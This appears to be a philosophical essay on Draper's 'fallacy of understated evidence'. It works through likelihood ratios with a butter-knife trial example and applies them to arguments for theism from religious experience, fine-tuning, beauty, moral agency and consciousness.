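The same arithmetic applies to any general fact. Its likelihood ratio is the average of the ratios for the more detailed ways it could be true, each weighted by its probability given the rival hypothesis and the general fact. So the possible details cannot all raise the support for a hypothesis or all lower it. If learning that the knife is a butter knife lowers the support for guilt, learning that it is some other kind must raise it. Likewise, a critic who says that the distribution of religious experiences counts against theism, given that there are such experiences, has to accept that some other distribution would have counted in favour of theism.

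Now suppose that a guilty buyer has a higher chance of choosing a butter knife, 0.25, while an innocent buyer's chance is still 0.5. The joint likelihoods are now 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.1 for guilt and 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 for innocence. The detail has halved the support for guilt, but the evidence still favours it by 2 to 1.

Draper does not account for this possibility when he says that the purchase is "of no consequence" if, given that the defendant bought a knife, a butter knife is more likely on innocence than on guilt. In the revised example, a butter knife is more likely on innocence, but the purchase still counts against the defendant. The detail has to be four times as likely on innocence as on guilt to cancel a general ratio of 4, and more than four times as likely to reverse it.

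Good (2003), in *The Accumulation of Imprecise Weights of Evidence*, takes the logarithm of each ratio, so that we can add instead of multiply, and calls the result the "weight of evidence". Alan Turing, who used this method to help break the German navy's Enigma cipher in the Second World War, measured the weight in decibans, which are ten times the logarithm to base 10. A ratio of 4 to 1 is about 6 decibans, and 1 to 10 is −10, so the butter knife in the original example leaves the prosecutor with −4. In the revised example, the detail subtracts only 3 decibans, which leaves him with 3.

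### Counting the purchase twice

The conditional probabilities are needed because buying a butter knife already includes buying a knife. In the original example, buying a knife has a likelihood ratio of 4 and buying a butter knife has a ratio of 0.4. Multiplying these ratios counts the knife purchase twice and gives 1.6, which wrongly favours guilt.

Good describes a similar mistake in court. A juror might count the defendant's presence in the dock as evidence of guilt, and then also count the evidence that put him there. Repetition does no harm if the juror judges each item given everything already counted, because a repeated item is then certain on both hypotheses and has a likelihood ratio of 1.

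The order in which we take the facts makes no difference to the total, but it can make a large difference to what each fact seems to contribute. Suppose the police learn that the defendant started a cooking class in the week he bought the knife. Imagine 100 guilty people and 100 innocent people in his position:

| | Of 100 guilty | Of 100 innocent |
|---|---|---|
| Bought a knife | 40 | 10 |
| Started a cooking class | 5 | 5 |
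| Did both | 2 | 4 |

If we take the knife first, it favours guilt by 4 to 1. Among the people who bought a knife, 5 percent of the guilty and 40 percent of the innocent started a class, so the class then favours innocence by 8 to 1. Together they favour innocence by 2 to 1.

If we consider the class first, it favours neither guilt nor innocence, since guilty and innocent people are equally likely to have started one. But among people who started a class, 40 percent of the guilty and 80 percent of the innocent bought a knife, so the purchase now favours innocence by 2 to 1 instead of favouring guilt. The combined support from the two facts is the same as before. Forensic statisticians know this effect. *Graphical probabilistic analysis of the combination of items of evidence* lists "directional change" among the interactions that make judging items of evidence together different from judging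 each one alone.

So how strongly the purchase points to guilt depends on what we have already taken into account. The same is true of religious experience. We can say first that it supports theism and then that its distribution takes away some of that support, or we can start with some other fact. The order is only a choice about presentation, because which hypothesis we should prefer depends on the total evidence.

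### Religious experience and moral agency

Draper applies this reasoning to religious experience in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. He compares theism with source physicalism, the view that the physical world came first and produced the mental. He grants that experiences that seem to be of God are more likely if God exists. But many people never have one, and those who do almost always have a prior belief in God or long exposure to a theistic religion. Given that such experiences occur, Draper says, these facts should surprise a theist and are exactly what a source physicalist would expect.

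The Secular Frontier's *Paul Draper, the Fallacy of Understated Evidence, Theism, and Naturalism* (2011) gathers further details from Draper's other writings. People who have theistic experiences follow radically different religious paths, and none of these paths produces far more moral good than all the others. Such experiences rarely comfort victims of tragedy.

Draper seems right about the direction of the detail ratio. If brains and cultures produce these experiences without God's help, we would expect people to experience the god they have been taught about. A theist can answer that God prefers to work through religious communities, or that believers are better at recognising God when they meet him. But such an answer helps only if we would have expected it of God beforehand, rather than adding it afterwards to make theism fit the pattern. It is also hard to see why God would seldom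 comfort the people who most need it.

It is much less clear how strongly the ratio favours the rival. If religious experience favoured theism by 50 to 1 and its distribution favoured the rival by 10 to 1, the two together would still favour theism by 5 to 1. Draper does not estimate either ratio. In the encyclopedia, he claims only that the more specific facts offset whatever force the general ones have "at least to some significant degree".

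He makes a similar point about moral agency. Theism gives more reason than source physicalism to expect beings who can choose between right and wrong. But given that such beings exist, source physicalism gives more reason to expect the many easily avoidable conditions that encourage them to behave badly or severely limit their freedom. Here too, one could accept both claims and still think the facts about moral agency favour theism overall.

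### Draper's two definitions

Draper calls the omission of such details "the fallacy of understated evidence", and he has defined it in two ways.

According to the 2008 essay for Internet Infidels, someone commits the fallacy by using a general fact about a topic to support a hypothesis when a more specific known fact about that topic "fails to support" it. The more specific fact is best read as one that includes the general fact, as "he bought a butter knife" includes "he bought a knife". Otherwise the definition would apply far too widely. For example, a prosecutor would commit the fallacy by leaving out that the knife shop also sells umbrellas, because that specific fact fails to support guilt, even though there is nothing wrong with leaving it out.

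In the later definition, which The Secular Frontier quotes from an unpublished paper by Draper, the arguer correctly identifies a general fact F that is more likely on theism than on naturalism, but ignores more specific facts that, *given F*, are more likely on naturalism than on theism. The encyclopedia version is nearly the same, but compares theism with source physicalism instead of naturalism.

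The 2008 definition requires the likelihood ratio of the full evidence to be 1 or below, whereas the later definition requires the detail ratio to be below 1. The prosecutor in the original butter-knife example understates the evidence under both definitions, because the detail ratio is 1 to 10 and the full evidence favours innocence. In the revised example, he does so only under the later definition, because the detail ratio is 1 to 2 but the full evidence still supports his case by 2 to 1.

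If F favours a hypothesis but the full evidence does not, the detail ratio must be below 1, because multiplying F's ratio, which is above 1, by the detail ratio gives 1 or less. The later definition therefore covers every argument that the 2008 definition covers, and others too. Draper may already have had the wider idea in mind in 2008, since he ends that essay by complaining that Collins's arguments make the evidence appear to favour theism "more than it really does".

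The wider definition has an advantage, because a detail that only weakens the evidence can still decide the case. Suppose the odds of guilt were 1 to 3 before anyone mentioned the knife. The knife alone, with a ratio of 4, makes guilt more probable than innocence, at 4 to 3. Learning that it was a butter knife lowers the ratio to 2, which leaves innocence more probable, at 3 to 2. A juror who heard about the knife but not its type would reach the wrong verdict, even though the full evidence about the knife does count against the defendant.

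But the later definition also applies to omissions that hardly matter. If a general fact favours theism by 1,000 to 1 and a detail favours naturalism by 2 to 1, the full evidence still favours theism by 500 to 1. It would be harsh to call leaving out that detail a fallacy. The encyclopedia version partly deals with this by requiring that the specific facts be "significantly" more probable on the rival. But a ratio of 2 is significant next to a general ratio of 4, and much less so next to one of 1,000. To show that an argument *fails*, a critic has to address the size of both ratios, not just prove that the arguer committed the fallacy in the later sense.

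### Is it a fallacy?

In the example, buying a knife is four times as likely if the defendant is guilty, and this remains true after we learn about the butter knife. Similarly, a theist who says only that the existence of religious experience favours theism over naturalism need not be mistaken, and a naturalist can agree.

The Secular Frontier's *An F-Inductive Argument from Consciousness for Theism, Revisited* (2020) defends a limited claim of this kind about consciousness. It answers the objection that nothing could be evidence for theism if theism is false with a legal example. Circumstantial evidence can support a defendant's innocence even when DNA evidence of guilt completely outweighs it. An atheist can therefore grant that some true evidence favours theism.

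The mistake is to infer "what we know about this topic favours theism" from "F favours theism". The stronger claim is about F together with the known details, so it also depends on the detail ratio. Many arguments contain this mistake because ordinary language does not distinguish the two claims. For example, "religious experience is evidence for God" could mean that the bare existence of such experiences is evidence, or that everything we know about them is.

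Draper questions whether the facts Collins discusses, when fully stated, favour theism over its rival. This objection concerns a step before any proof of God's existence, so it applies even though Collins never meant his design arguments to provide one.

Further information can't make a deductively valid argument invalid, but it can undermine an argument from probability. In *The principle of total evidence reprised*, Taroni, Aitken and colleagues quote the philosopher Wesley Salmon, who says that even if our evidence is true and makes a hypothesis almost certain, we may not infer the hypothesis unless that evidence includes everything relevant that is available. The prosecutor calculates correctly from the bare purchase, but he goes wrong in how he uses the result.

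For this reason a logician might hesitate to call the omission a fallacy. But Draper uses the word to mean only a mistake in reasoning, and in that sense the label seems fair. He adds that the mistake is the same whether or not anyone intends to mislead.

Good gives a real example that looks like an honest oversight. The lawyer Alan Dershowitz argued that courts should not admit evidence that a husband had battered his wife, because batterers seldom murder their wives. That is true of batterers in general, but in a murder trial we also know that somebody killed the wife. Good used the statistics Dershowitz quoted to calculate that if the husband battered her about once a year, the odds that he was the killer are about 10 to 1, before counting any other evidence. The fact that she was murdered makes the battery much stronger evidence against him, so leaving that fact out favoured the defence.

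### More details, and details that do not matter

A further detail can reverse the support again. Suppose the police find that the defendant had ground his butter knife to a point. If the probability of his doing this, given that he bought a butter knife, is 0.2 if he is guilty and 0.002 if he is innocent, the new detail favours guilt by 100 to 1. Since the earlier evidence favoured innocence by 5 to 2, the total evidence now favours guilt by 40 to 1.

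The formula extends to any number of details, each adding a ratio that is judged given everything already counted. So a critic who answers the prosecutor by mentioning the butter knife, but not the point on it, has also understated the evidence. Draper's "almost always" allows for people who had a religious experience without any prior belief or long exposure to religion. A theist could argue that, given the usual pattern, these exceptions are more likely if God exists. Draper's definitions do not settle whether this is right, because both apply as soon as there is *some* detail of the right kind, whatever other details would add.

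It does not follow that one should discount every general fact because some undiscovered detail might reverse it. An undiscovered detail might also strengthen it, and the ratio for the general fact already averages over the possibilities. The Rule of Total Evidence concerns the evidence one has. (A juror who suspects that the prosecutor is choosing his words can go a little further. If the defendant had bought a hunting knife, the prosecutor would probably have said so.)

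Many details make no difference. If 30 percent of butter knives have red handles, and neither a guilty nor an innocent buyer cares about the colour, a red handle has a likelihood ratio of 1. Adding it lowers the joint likelihoods from 0.02 and 0.05 to 0.006 and 0.015, but the evidence still favours innocence by 5 to 2. Adding the knife's serial number would make both likelihoods tiny but leave their ratio unchanged. For the same reason, the extreme improbability of the world's exact details on theism is an objection to theism only if those details are less improbable on the rival hypothesis.

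But a detail that is irrelevant by itself can matter alongside other evidence, as the cooking class did. In a passage that Taroni and colleagues quote, Carnap complains that writers on probability leave out much of the available information as though it were irrelevant, even though strict irrelevance is "much more rare than is usually assumed".

### Does it matter whether the facts share a topic?

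Both of Draper's definitions require the specific fact to be about the same topic as the general one, but the derivation of the formula does not use this requirement. Any fact S that is more likely on naturalism than on theism, given F, reduces the support for theism by the same rule.

It is often unclear what a topic includes. The table of Draper's examples in The Secular Frontier pairs a general fact, the finite age of the universe, with the fact that humans occupy no privileged position in space or time. According to a note to the table, Draper had mentioned both facts under the heading of "cosmological evidence", which seemed a good enough reason to list them together. But humans' position is not a detail of the universe's age. If Draper had mentioned the two facts under separate headings, they would have belonged to different topics, but their joint likelihoods would have been the same.

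Pain is another example, since it bears on consciousness as well as evil. The Secular Frontier's *Victor Reppert’s Anti-Naturalistic Argument from Pain* replies to the philosopher Victor Reppert, who points out that pain presupposes consciousness. The post grants for the sake of argument that consciousness is more likely on theism. But the kinds and distribution of pain, it argues, could still be more likely on naturalism, just as buying a butter knife can favour innocence although it presupposes buying a knife.

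A murder trial in Venice shows why someone reaching a verdict must consider evidence on more than one topic. According to Taroni and colleagues, the court considered only one piece of forensic evidence, a DNA result that linked the victim to a necklace from the suspect's flat. Nobody could rule out that the laboratory had contaminated the sample, a detail about the DNA itself. Investigators had also found a fingermark in the victim's blood that matched neither the victim nor the suspect. The fingermark is a different topic from the necklace, but it bears just as directly on who committed the murder.

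The same point applies to people who combine many arguments for God. In *Philosophical Gerrymandering and Cumulative Case Arguments For Theism*, exapologist imagines that five facts, including fine-tuning and religious experience, raise the probability of theism to 90 percent. Adding contrary facts, such as apparently pointless suffering and religious diversity, lowers it to about 50 percent. If theism and naturalism were the only options, the contrary facts would together be about nine times as probable on naturalism as on theism. These figures are illustrative, but someone who stopped at 90 percent would have broken the Rule of Total Evidence even if each of the five arguments had included everything known about its own topic.

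Draper's emphasis on topics still has a practical reason behind it. When a prosecutor says that the defendant bought a knife, the jury assumes that nothing else known about the knife matters much, but expects to hear about the alibi separately. Similarly, readers of an argument from religious experience don't assume that it has dealt with suffering, but they may well assume that it has dealt with what we know about religious experience. If the argument leaves out those details, they may never be counted. Facts that belong to two topics may instead be counted twice. For example, someone might include pain when weighing consciousness and then count the same pain again as part of the problem of evil.

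## Design arguments and the exchange between Draper and Collins

Draper set out the charge of understated evidence at length in 2008, in an online debate with Robin Collins. As far as he knew, nobody had raised the objection before. Collins had offered three design arguments, based on the fine-tuning of the universe for life, the beauty of its laws and our ability to understand them. Draper thinks all three leave out known facts that favour naturalism.

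### The fine-tuning argument

Collins presents his case in *The Case for Cosmic Design* (Internet Infidels, 2008). He starts with the laws of nature. Without a law of gravity, for example, matter would not clump together into stars and planets. He then turns to the constants of physics, fixed numbers that determine things like the strength of gravity. If gravity were a billion times stronger, it would crush any animal of roughly human size on a planet like ours. Even that increase covers only a tiny part of the range of force strengths, because the strongest force in nature is 10⁴⁰ times as strong as gravity. His most impressive example is the cosmological constant, which affects how fast space expands. If it were too large, galaxies could not form, and if it were too small, the universe would collapse before life could evolve. Collins says it has to be right to about one part in 10⁵³.

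He compares theism with single-universe naturalism, on which our one universe is a brute fact. The argument has two premises:

1. A life-permitting universe is very surprising on single-universe naturalism, because only a tiny part of the range of possible values permits life.
2. It is not very surprising on theism, because a perfectly good God would have reason to create conscious moral agents.

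Collins argues that fine-tuning is very improbable under single-universe naturalism but not improbable under theism, and concludes that it is strong evidence for theism over single-universe naturalism. He needs both premises because improbable things happen all the time. Every ink blot has an improbable shape, but a blot that looks like Abraham Lincoln suggests that somebody drew it, because a person might well choose to draw that shape.

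Draper pointed out that Collins sometimes seemed to be arguing only for a designer of some sort. A designer with unknown motives gives us no reason to expect life, so the second premise would fail. Collins agreed, and said he now thinks "design" is the wrong way to frame the argument. The argument therefore depends on God's goodness. Draper's main objection is that a good and all-powerful God would probably have made something other than us.

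### Claim D

The evidence in Collins's argument is that intelligent life exists in some universe. In his essay for Internet Infidels, Draper replies that we know more than this, since the only intelligent life we know of is human and lives in this universe. His claim D is that, given intelligent life somewhere, this more specific fact is "very many times more probable" on single-universe naturalism than on theism. In the two-factor formula, Collins says that the general ratio is far above 1, and Draper says that the detail ratio is far below 1.

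Draper does not think he has to prove D. He says that if Collins cannot show that D is false, the full evidence does not *clearly* favour theism. Putting the burden on Collins is reasonable, since he is making the argument. But even if D is true, the full evidence could still favour theism, just as buying a butter knife could still count against the defendant. Draper uses "very many times" for both ratios, which makes it easy to overlook that one may be much larger than the other.

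### Life in this universe

Draper gives two reasons for D, and one of them concerns where the life is. If there is only one universe and it contains intelligent life, then that life must be in this universe. On theism it need not be, because God may have made many universes and put life in a different one. (Draper says Collins admits that theism makes many universes likely. Collins's opening case says only that God could have made them, but his reply does call it likely.)

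Collins answers that "human life exists in this universe" is a tautology. He argues that we can't step outside our universe to identify it, so "this universe" can only mean the one we inhabit. The sentence then means that human life exists in the universe where humans live.

This seems too quick. We could point to a star and use "this universe" to mean whichever universe contains that star. That universe might have had no life in it, even though nobody would then have been there to point to the star.

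Even so, Draper's reason is weak. Suppose that God makes a hundred universes and puts intelligent life in half of them. Given that our universe exists, the probability that it has life is one half, compared with one on single-universe naturalism, so the detail favors naturalism by only a factor of two. A God who makes universes mainly for life would put it in most of them, which would make the factor even smaller. If we instead treat our universe's existence as evidence rather than background knowledge, naturalism's advantage may disappear, because our universe is more likely to exist if there are many universes. The same choice of background knowledge divides people over the multiverse.

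### Would God make humans?

Draper puts more weight on the kind of life we find. An all-powerful God could make countless kinds of intelligent creature, many of them far more impressive than us. By that standard, he says, humans are "a hair's breadth away from monkeys" in intelligence. If single-universe naturalism is true, we should expect any intelligent life to be fairly unimpressive, because the more intelligent a creature is, the less likely unguided processes are to produce it.

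Humans also have faults that make them a strange choice. Draper says that we are naturally selfish, territorial and aggressive, and that our lives are too short for us to improve much. We are deeply ignorant about moral and religious questions, and we tend to side with people like ourselves.

One might reply that God would want flawed creatures because they would need him to be "saved". Draper answers that a morally perfect God would not need to glorify himself by making deeply flawed beings and then rescuing them. He also doubts that we could have a meaningful relationship with God, whose mind would be much further from ours than ours is from an earthworm's. He admits there seems to be no way to settle this, but thinks the uncertainty is enough to defeat the reply.

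Draper is probably right that, given intelligent life, the existence of humans is less surprising on naturalism than on theism, but that may not offset the evidence from fine-tuning. In *Divine psychology and cosmic fine-tuning* (2024), Donahue cites an estimate by the cosmologist Luke Barnes that all the known fine-tuning together has a probability of 1 in 10¹³⁶ on naturalism. Even if a life-permitting universe has only one chance in a trillion on theism, it is still 10¹²⁴ times more probable on theism than on naturalism. To cancel that ratio, the existence of humans, given intelligent life, would have to be 10¹²⁴ times more probable on naturalism than on theism. Draper's list of human failings does not support a ratio that large.

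He does say that God could probably make infinitely many kinds of creature. If all were equally probable, the probability of each kind would be zero, including humans and the most impressive creatures. Donahue uses an example to show what is wrong with counting options this way. If the stars rearranged themselves to spell out the Nicene Creed, an early statement of Christian belief, it would be silly to deny that this was evidence for God just because he could have revealed himself in countless other ways.

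Draper could object that Collins also counts options, since one part in 10⁵³ is a probability only if equal ranges of the cosmological constant are equally probable on naturalism. Collins would then have to explain why he may count values if Draper may not count creatures. The best answer is probably that theism implies something about what God prefers, whereas single-universe naturalism implies nothing about which constants to expect. But this answer helps Draper too, since one might expect a God who values intelligence to want more of it than we have.

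Another problem with D is that it concerns the intelligent life *we know of*. Suppose God made a thousand kinds of intelligent being, including humans, and gave each its own universe. Humans would find only humans, just as we do. The fact in D would then be surprising only if it were surprising that God included humans at all. The objection that we had only one chance in a thousand of being the humans treats us as if we had existed beforehand and were waiting to find out which kind of being we would be.

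### Vulnerable agents and their suffering

Collins's reply about humans also relies on God's making other creatures. Collins therefore needs to show only that beings like us add value to reality overall, not that we are better than the alternatives. He argues that people can act with courage and self-sacrificial love only if they have something to lose, and that they can make a real difference to one another only if they can do harm as well as good. Following Swinburne, he argues that this kind of responsibility requires bodies, through which others can affect us. God would therefore have significant reason to make embodied, vulnerable moral agents.

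This is a good answer to the argument from better alternatives. Someone filling a large library does not have to think that each book is the best one ever written. But the answer explains only some of the traits on Draper's list. Courage requires danger, and a person can't overcome selfishness without first being selfish. It is harder to see why these goods would require such short lives, or so much ignorance about religion.

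It is also unclear whether the goods require bodies. Donahue, who defends the fine-tuning argument, thinks Swinburne has not shown that non-physical beings would lack these goods. Sinhababu (2016) argues in *Divine Fine-Tuning vs. Electrons in Love* that God could have chosen different laws connecting mind and matter. With sufficiently permissive laws, even electrons could have minds, and any physical constants would permit intelligent life.

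Donahue proposes to treat the actual laws connecting mind and matter as background knowledge. A court does something similar with the exact position of a fingerprint on a gun, which is no more likely if the defendant is guilty than if he is innocent. Donahue allows this only when neither hypothesis makes the fact more probable than the other does. He thinks the laws meet this condition, but that is doubtful. On naturalism minds almost certainly need bodies, while on theism at least one mind, God's, has no body. In a 2004 article discussed in Secular Frontier's *The Evidential Argument from Moral Agency Revisited*, Draper says that, given that moral agents exist, their embodiment slightly favours naturalism.

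Draper's objection led Collins to a problem he considers "more serious". He had always assumed that one could discuss fine-tuning and evil separately. But agents who are vulnerable to one another will almost certainly suffer, both from natural causes and from other people's choices. God could prevent this only by intervening constantly, which would defeat the point of making them vulnerable. Collins says that without some justification for the suffering, it is not clear that a reality containing such agents is better than one without them.

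This is a large concession, because the value of vulnerable agents was Collins's reason for thinking God would make a universe like ours. He can't include the benefits of vulnerability when he estimates the likelihood of life on theism and leave its harms for a separate debate.

Collins still thinks that fine-tuning and evil together favour theism. He argues that, unless we have good reason to believe that the goods could not outweigh the evil, we can be more confident that our universe is improbable on single-universe naturalism than that it is improbable on theism. This reply is reasonable. Suppose there is an even chance that the goods outweigh the evil, and that if they do, there is one chance in ten that God would make such a universe. Its likelihood on theism is then at least 5 percent, far higher than one in 10⁵³.

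But "evil exists" is itself a general fact. Collins has added to his evidence only that some suffering exists, not how much there is or who suffers. Draper's own argument from suffering relies on such details, so Collins's repaired argument may still understate the evidence.

Sceptical theists would find it hard to use this defence, because they respond to the problem of evil by denying that we have much insight into what God would do. Boyce (2026), in *Sceptical theists can endorse the fine-tuning argument*, points out that standard versions of the fine-tuning argument require this insight, though he thinks sceptical theism and the argument are compatible. Donahue (2024), in *Sceptical theism undermines the fine-tuning argument. Mostly*, finds only one argument for sceptical theism that does not undercut the fine-tuning argument.

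### Probabilistic tension

Collins also objects to Draper's description of single-universe naturalism as the view that physical reality consists of nothing more than *our own* cosmos. Collins says this builds our universe into the hypothesis. In his own version, he states only that there is one universe and leaves open what it is like.

A naturalist could enlarge the hypothesis by adding that the one universe has a structure that permits embodied moral agents. The structure would then be unsurprising, but Collins says the enlarged hypothesis has "probabilistic tension", which means that one part of it is very improbable given another part.

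He illustrates this with a murder trial in which fingerprints on the weapon match the defendant's. The defence could claim that the defendant never touched the weapon and that somebody with almost identical fingerprints did. The match would be expected if that story were true, so it doesn't favour guilt over the story. Jurors should still reject the story, because two people hardly ever have almost identical fingerprints.

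Write N₁ for single-universe naturalism and A for the structure that permits agents. Then

P(N₁ & A) = P(N₁) × P(A | N₁).

If A has one chance in a million given N₁, then adding A to N₁ doesn't help the naturalist, because it makes the likelihood of A a million times greater but the prior probability of the hypothesis a million times smaller.

Collins is right about this, but Draper does not need the enlarged hypothesis. Claim D concerns what we should expect *given* that intelligent life exists. The general ratio already includes the improbability of life on naturalism, so Draper can accept Collins's definition and still argue that it is surprising that God would choose to create humans.

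The same test applies to theism if we enlarge it to say that God exists and wanted to make vulnerable moral agents. Collins sees no comparable tension between these two claims, because he thinks that such agents are good overall and that a perfectly free God would want whatever is good. But Donahue shows that adding God's intentions to theism only moves the uncertainty about them from the likelihood to the prior probability. Draper could also say that "God exists" and "God chose to make humans" are in tension, given the other creatures God could have made. To decide whether they are, we need the same judgement about God's preferences that we needed for D.

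Collins concludes that, other things equal, we should choose the hypothesis with the least *known* tension. He says we know that naturalism has a lot of tension, but we don't know this about theism. In a note he adds that this assumes theists can largely neutralise the evidence from evil, so his argument depends on the outcome of the debate about evil.

### Beauty and intelligibility

Jeff Lowder's table of Draper's examples in The Secular Frontier covers several other arguments for theism. Some entries are stronger than others, and a few differ from what Draper says elsewhere.

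Collins's argument from the beauty of the laws of physics starts from the fact that physicists have often found accurate theories by looking for elegant equations. He thinks this is surprising unless someone designed the universe with beauty in mind. Here he compares theism with naturalism in general, by which he means the view that physical reality did not come from a transcendent intelligence.

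Draper replies that if "elegant" just means simple, elegance is not surprising on naturalism, because a uniform world is intrinsically more probable than a varied one. Collins answers that he means simplicity *with variety*, an idea from the eighteenth-century artist William Hogarth. A straight line is simple but boring, while a line winding around a cone is elegant. This distinction answers Draper's point about simplicity, since a universe of two particles moving at constant speed would be much simpler than ours.

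Draper adds the more specific claim that the universe has plenty of visual beauty but relatively little beauty of sound or touch. Collins does not respond. The claim may be true, but it is hard to measure, and its likelihood on theism is a guess. Moral perfection does not imply that God would distribute beauty evenly among the senses, and Draper does not explain why naturalism would lead us to expect more visual beauty. He also changes the subject somewhat, from the elegance of equations to beauty perceived through the senses.

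Lowder's table adds the biological role of pain and pleasure, and the abundance of tragedy, both from Draper's 2002 chapter *Seeking But Not Believing*. Both concern suffering more than beauty, so they belong with the evidence from evil.

Draper has a stronger case on intelligibility. He grants that a highly intelligible universe is somewhat more likely on theism. But given that we can understand the universe, he argues, the fact that we can understand so much of it without mentioning the supernatural is much more likely on naturalism. He thinks the two facts roughly cancel out.

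This specific fact is well supported. As Draper notes in his introduction to the debates, the search for natural causes has been extremely successful, and there are no clear cases of supernatural intervention. We should also expect this fact if naturalism is true, because then there are only natural causes to find. Collins does not address it in his reply.

It is less certain how surprising the fact is on theism. If its likelihood is 1 on naturalism and one half on theism, it favours naturalism by only 2 to 1. To favour naturalism by 10 to 1, it would need a likelihood of one tenth on theism. But we are already taking it as given that the universe is intelligible, and a God who wanted people to discover its laws would have a reason not to interrupt those laws too often.

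### Moral agency and religious experience

Draper himself developed an argument for theism from moral agency in the 2004 article. He defines a moral agent as someone who has duties to others and can deserve praise or blame for fulfilling or neglecting them. He argues that embodied moral agents are much more probable on theism than on naturalism. Their special worth would give God a reason to create them, and they need a kind of free will that Draper thinks fits poorly with naturalism. Fine-tuning strengthens the argument, because on naturalism moral agents almost certainly depend on life.

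Secular Frontier calls this the best argument for theism its author has seen, but he is undecided whether we have such free will. He also raises Draper's point that many conditions severely limit people's freedom, and is unsure which way the full evidence points.

Such conditions undoubtedly exist, with dementia and severe addiction being familiar examples. We also have some basis for estimating their likelihood on theism, because it is connected to the argument's own premise that God values moral agency. The more confident we are in that premise, the more surprising it is that God lets illness destroy so much moral agency. A theist could appeal to Collins's point that people must be able to make a real difference to one another, including by damaging one another's freedom. That might explain what parents do to children, but it does not explain dementia.

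Lowder's entries on religious experience need a small correction. He writes in the table that such experiences rarely comfort victims of tragedy. Draper made a weaker claim in a 1998 debate with the Christian philosopher William Lane Craig, according to Secular Frontier's *Summary and Assessment of the Craig-Draper Debate on the Existence of God* (2016). He said that some victims report feeling God's comforting presence and many others don't. This claim is easier to defend, and Draper thought it was enough to favour naturalism strongly. He also argued that God does not clearly reveal which religious path people should take.

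Craig replied that Draper's facts are not improbable on *Christian* theism. That may be so, but Christian theism adds doctrines to theism and so has a lower prior probability. If those doctrines are what make the facts likely, Craig has to take the lower prior into account as well.

We can only guess how often God would comfort people in distress, since he might have reasons we don't know about. But the value of vulnerability is not an obvious reason for him to withhold comfort, because a person can face danger with courage and still feel that God is there.

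## Consciousness and its dependence on the brain

Some theists think that any experience, religious or not, is evidence for God. A being is conscious in this sense if it has experiences such as seeing red or feeling pain. Draper agrees that the existence of conscious beings favours theism. But he thinks arguments from consciousness leave out how heavily experience and personality depend on the brain, and that this dependence favours naturalism.

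### Swinburne, Moreland and Oppy

Swinburne (2015), in *The argument from souls to God*, holds that each of us is essentially a soul, and that brain events cause most of our mental life. He thinks God has a reason to create such beings, and that laws linking souls to brains would be very improbable unless God had made them. He adds that no scientific law could explain why your brain is linked to your soul instead of some other possible soul, but that God could have picked one, as people do when their options are equally good.

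J. P. Moreland argues by elimination. Oppy, in *Consciousness, Theism and Naturalism*, quotes the argument in nine steps, which come to this:

1. There are mental events, and they are not physical.
2. Particular kinds of mental event regularly accompany particular kinds of physical event.
3. Something explains this, and the explanation is either scientific or personal, meaning that it appeals to what somebody intended.
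4. The explanation is not scientific.
5. So it is personal, and the person is God.

Swinburne and Moreland both treat the connection between mind and body as something that needs explaining, and offer God as the explanation. Draper asks how likely the connection is on each hypothesis, given that there are conscious creatures. An argument can include a fact without weighing it in this way. Moreland's second step is also weaker than the claim that consciousness depends on the brain, because it could be true even if souls would function perfectly well without brains.

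Oppy compares Moreland's theism with a naturalism on which experiences are natural processes, mostly in the brain. Theism adds a second kind of reality, of causation and of explanation, and Oppy cannot see how these additions help us understand experience. If it is hard to see how an experience could be a process in the brain, it is no easier to see how it could be a process outside space and time that somehow stays coordinated with the brain.

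The complaint about complexity mostly concerns theism's prior probability, so it leaves open whether consciousness is evidence for theism. The complaint about understanding is a good objection to Moreland's argument, which depends on God explaining something, but it has less force against an argument that only compares likelihoods. Your friend's love of throwing surprise parties makes a surprise party more likely, even if you have no idea how he would keep it secret.

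### Page's argument from the laws of nature

Page (2020), in *Arguing to Theism from Consciousness*, compares likelihoods. He defines naturalism as the view that there is no God, only the natural world, and sets aside versions on which nature aims to produce minds. For simplicity, he assumes that either theism or naturalism is true.

He begins with a weak argument. Suppose the probability that there are conscious creatures is 75 percent on theism and 50 percent on naturalism. If the two hypotheses start equally probable, the existence of conscious creatures raises the probability of theism to 60 percent. The figure for theism is no higher than 75 percent because a perfectly good God might create nothing. The figure for naturalism is little more than a guess, since nobody knows how many of the worlds that could exist without God have laws that make consciousness easy to produce.

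Page's stronger argument takes our laws of nature as given. This rules out both a God who creates nothing and godless worlds with more helpful laws. He then argues that consciousness is likely on theism. A loving God would probably want conscious creatures to share his life with. Most worlds good enough for God to create would also contain conscious beings, because so many good things require them. On naturalism, no one intended consciousness to exist. Evolution favours creatures for what they do, and Page thinks a creature could do all the same things without feeling anything.

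The possibilities that Page rules out must still be included in the overall assessment of theism. If there is one chance in four that God creates nothing, then theism makes it less likely that there are any laws of nature, which counts against theism before consciousness is considered. Page recognizes that the laws may change the odds, but he assumes for the sake of argument that they don't, and tells readers who disagree to adjust the prior odds. That is reasonable, but his stronger argument then looks stronger partly because he has moved some of the evidence against theism into the prior odds.

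It also matters which laws we take as given. If they include one that makes certain kinds of brain conscious, and such brains are likely to evolve, then consciousness is likely even without God. Page replies that we could take as given only the laws about physical causes and physical effects. This seems the right choice, but the connection between brains and experience is then no longer background knowledge, so we have to count what we know about it as evidence.

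### Whose consciousness?

Jeff Lowder has a simpler way to get a high likelihood of consciousness on theism. In his 2020 post on The Secular Frontier, he relies on the point, mentioned earlier, that God's existence entails God's own consciousness. The likelihood would then be 1, whatever God wanted to create.

This probability is 1 only if the evidence is "something is conscious" and God's own mind is enough to make that true. But we learned that something is conscious from our own case, not by observing God's mind. Suppose a detective thinks that a left-handed burglar broke into an office, which entails that somebody left-handed was in the building that night. The night guard turns out to be left-handed. That makes the entailed claim true, but it doesn't support the detective's theory, because a burglary wouldn't make the guard any more likely to be left-handed.

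We can apply the two-factor formula to Page's first set of numbers, using "creatures" for any conscious beings other than God. "Something is conscious" has a likelihood of 1 on theism and 0.5 on naturalism, so it favours theism by 2 to 1. Given that something is conscious, the probability that there are conscious creatures is 0.75 on theism and 1 on naturalism, since on naturalism any conscious being is a creature. Multiplying 2 by 0.75 gives 1.5, the same ratio we get from Page's numbers directly. An argument that uses only the first ratio therefore understates the evidence, even before we consider how consciousness depends on the brain.

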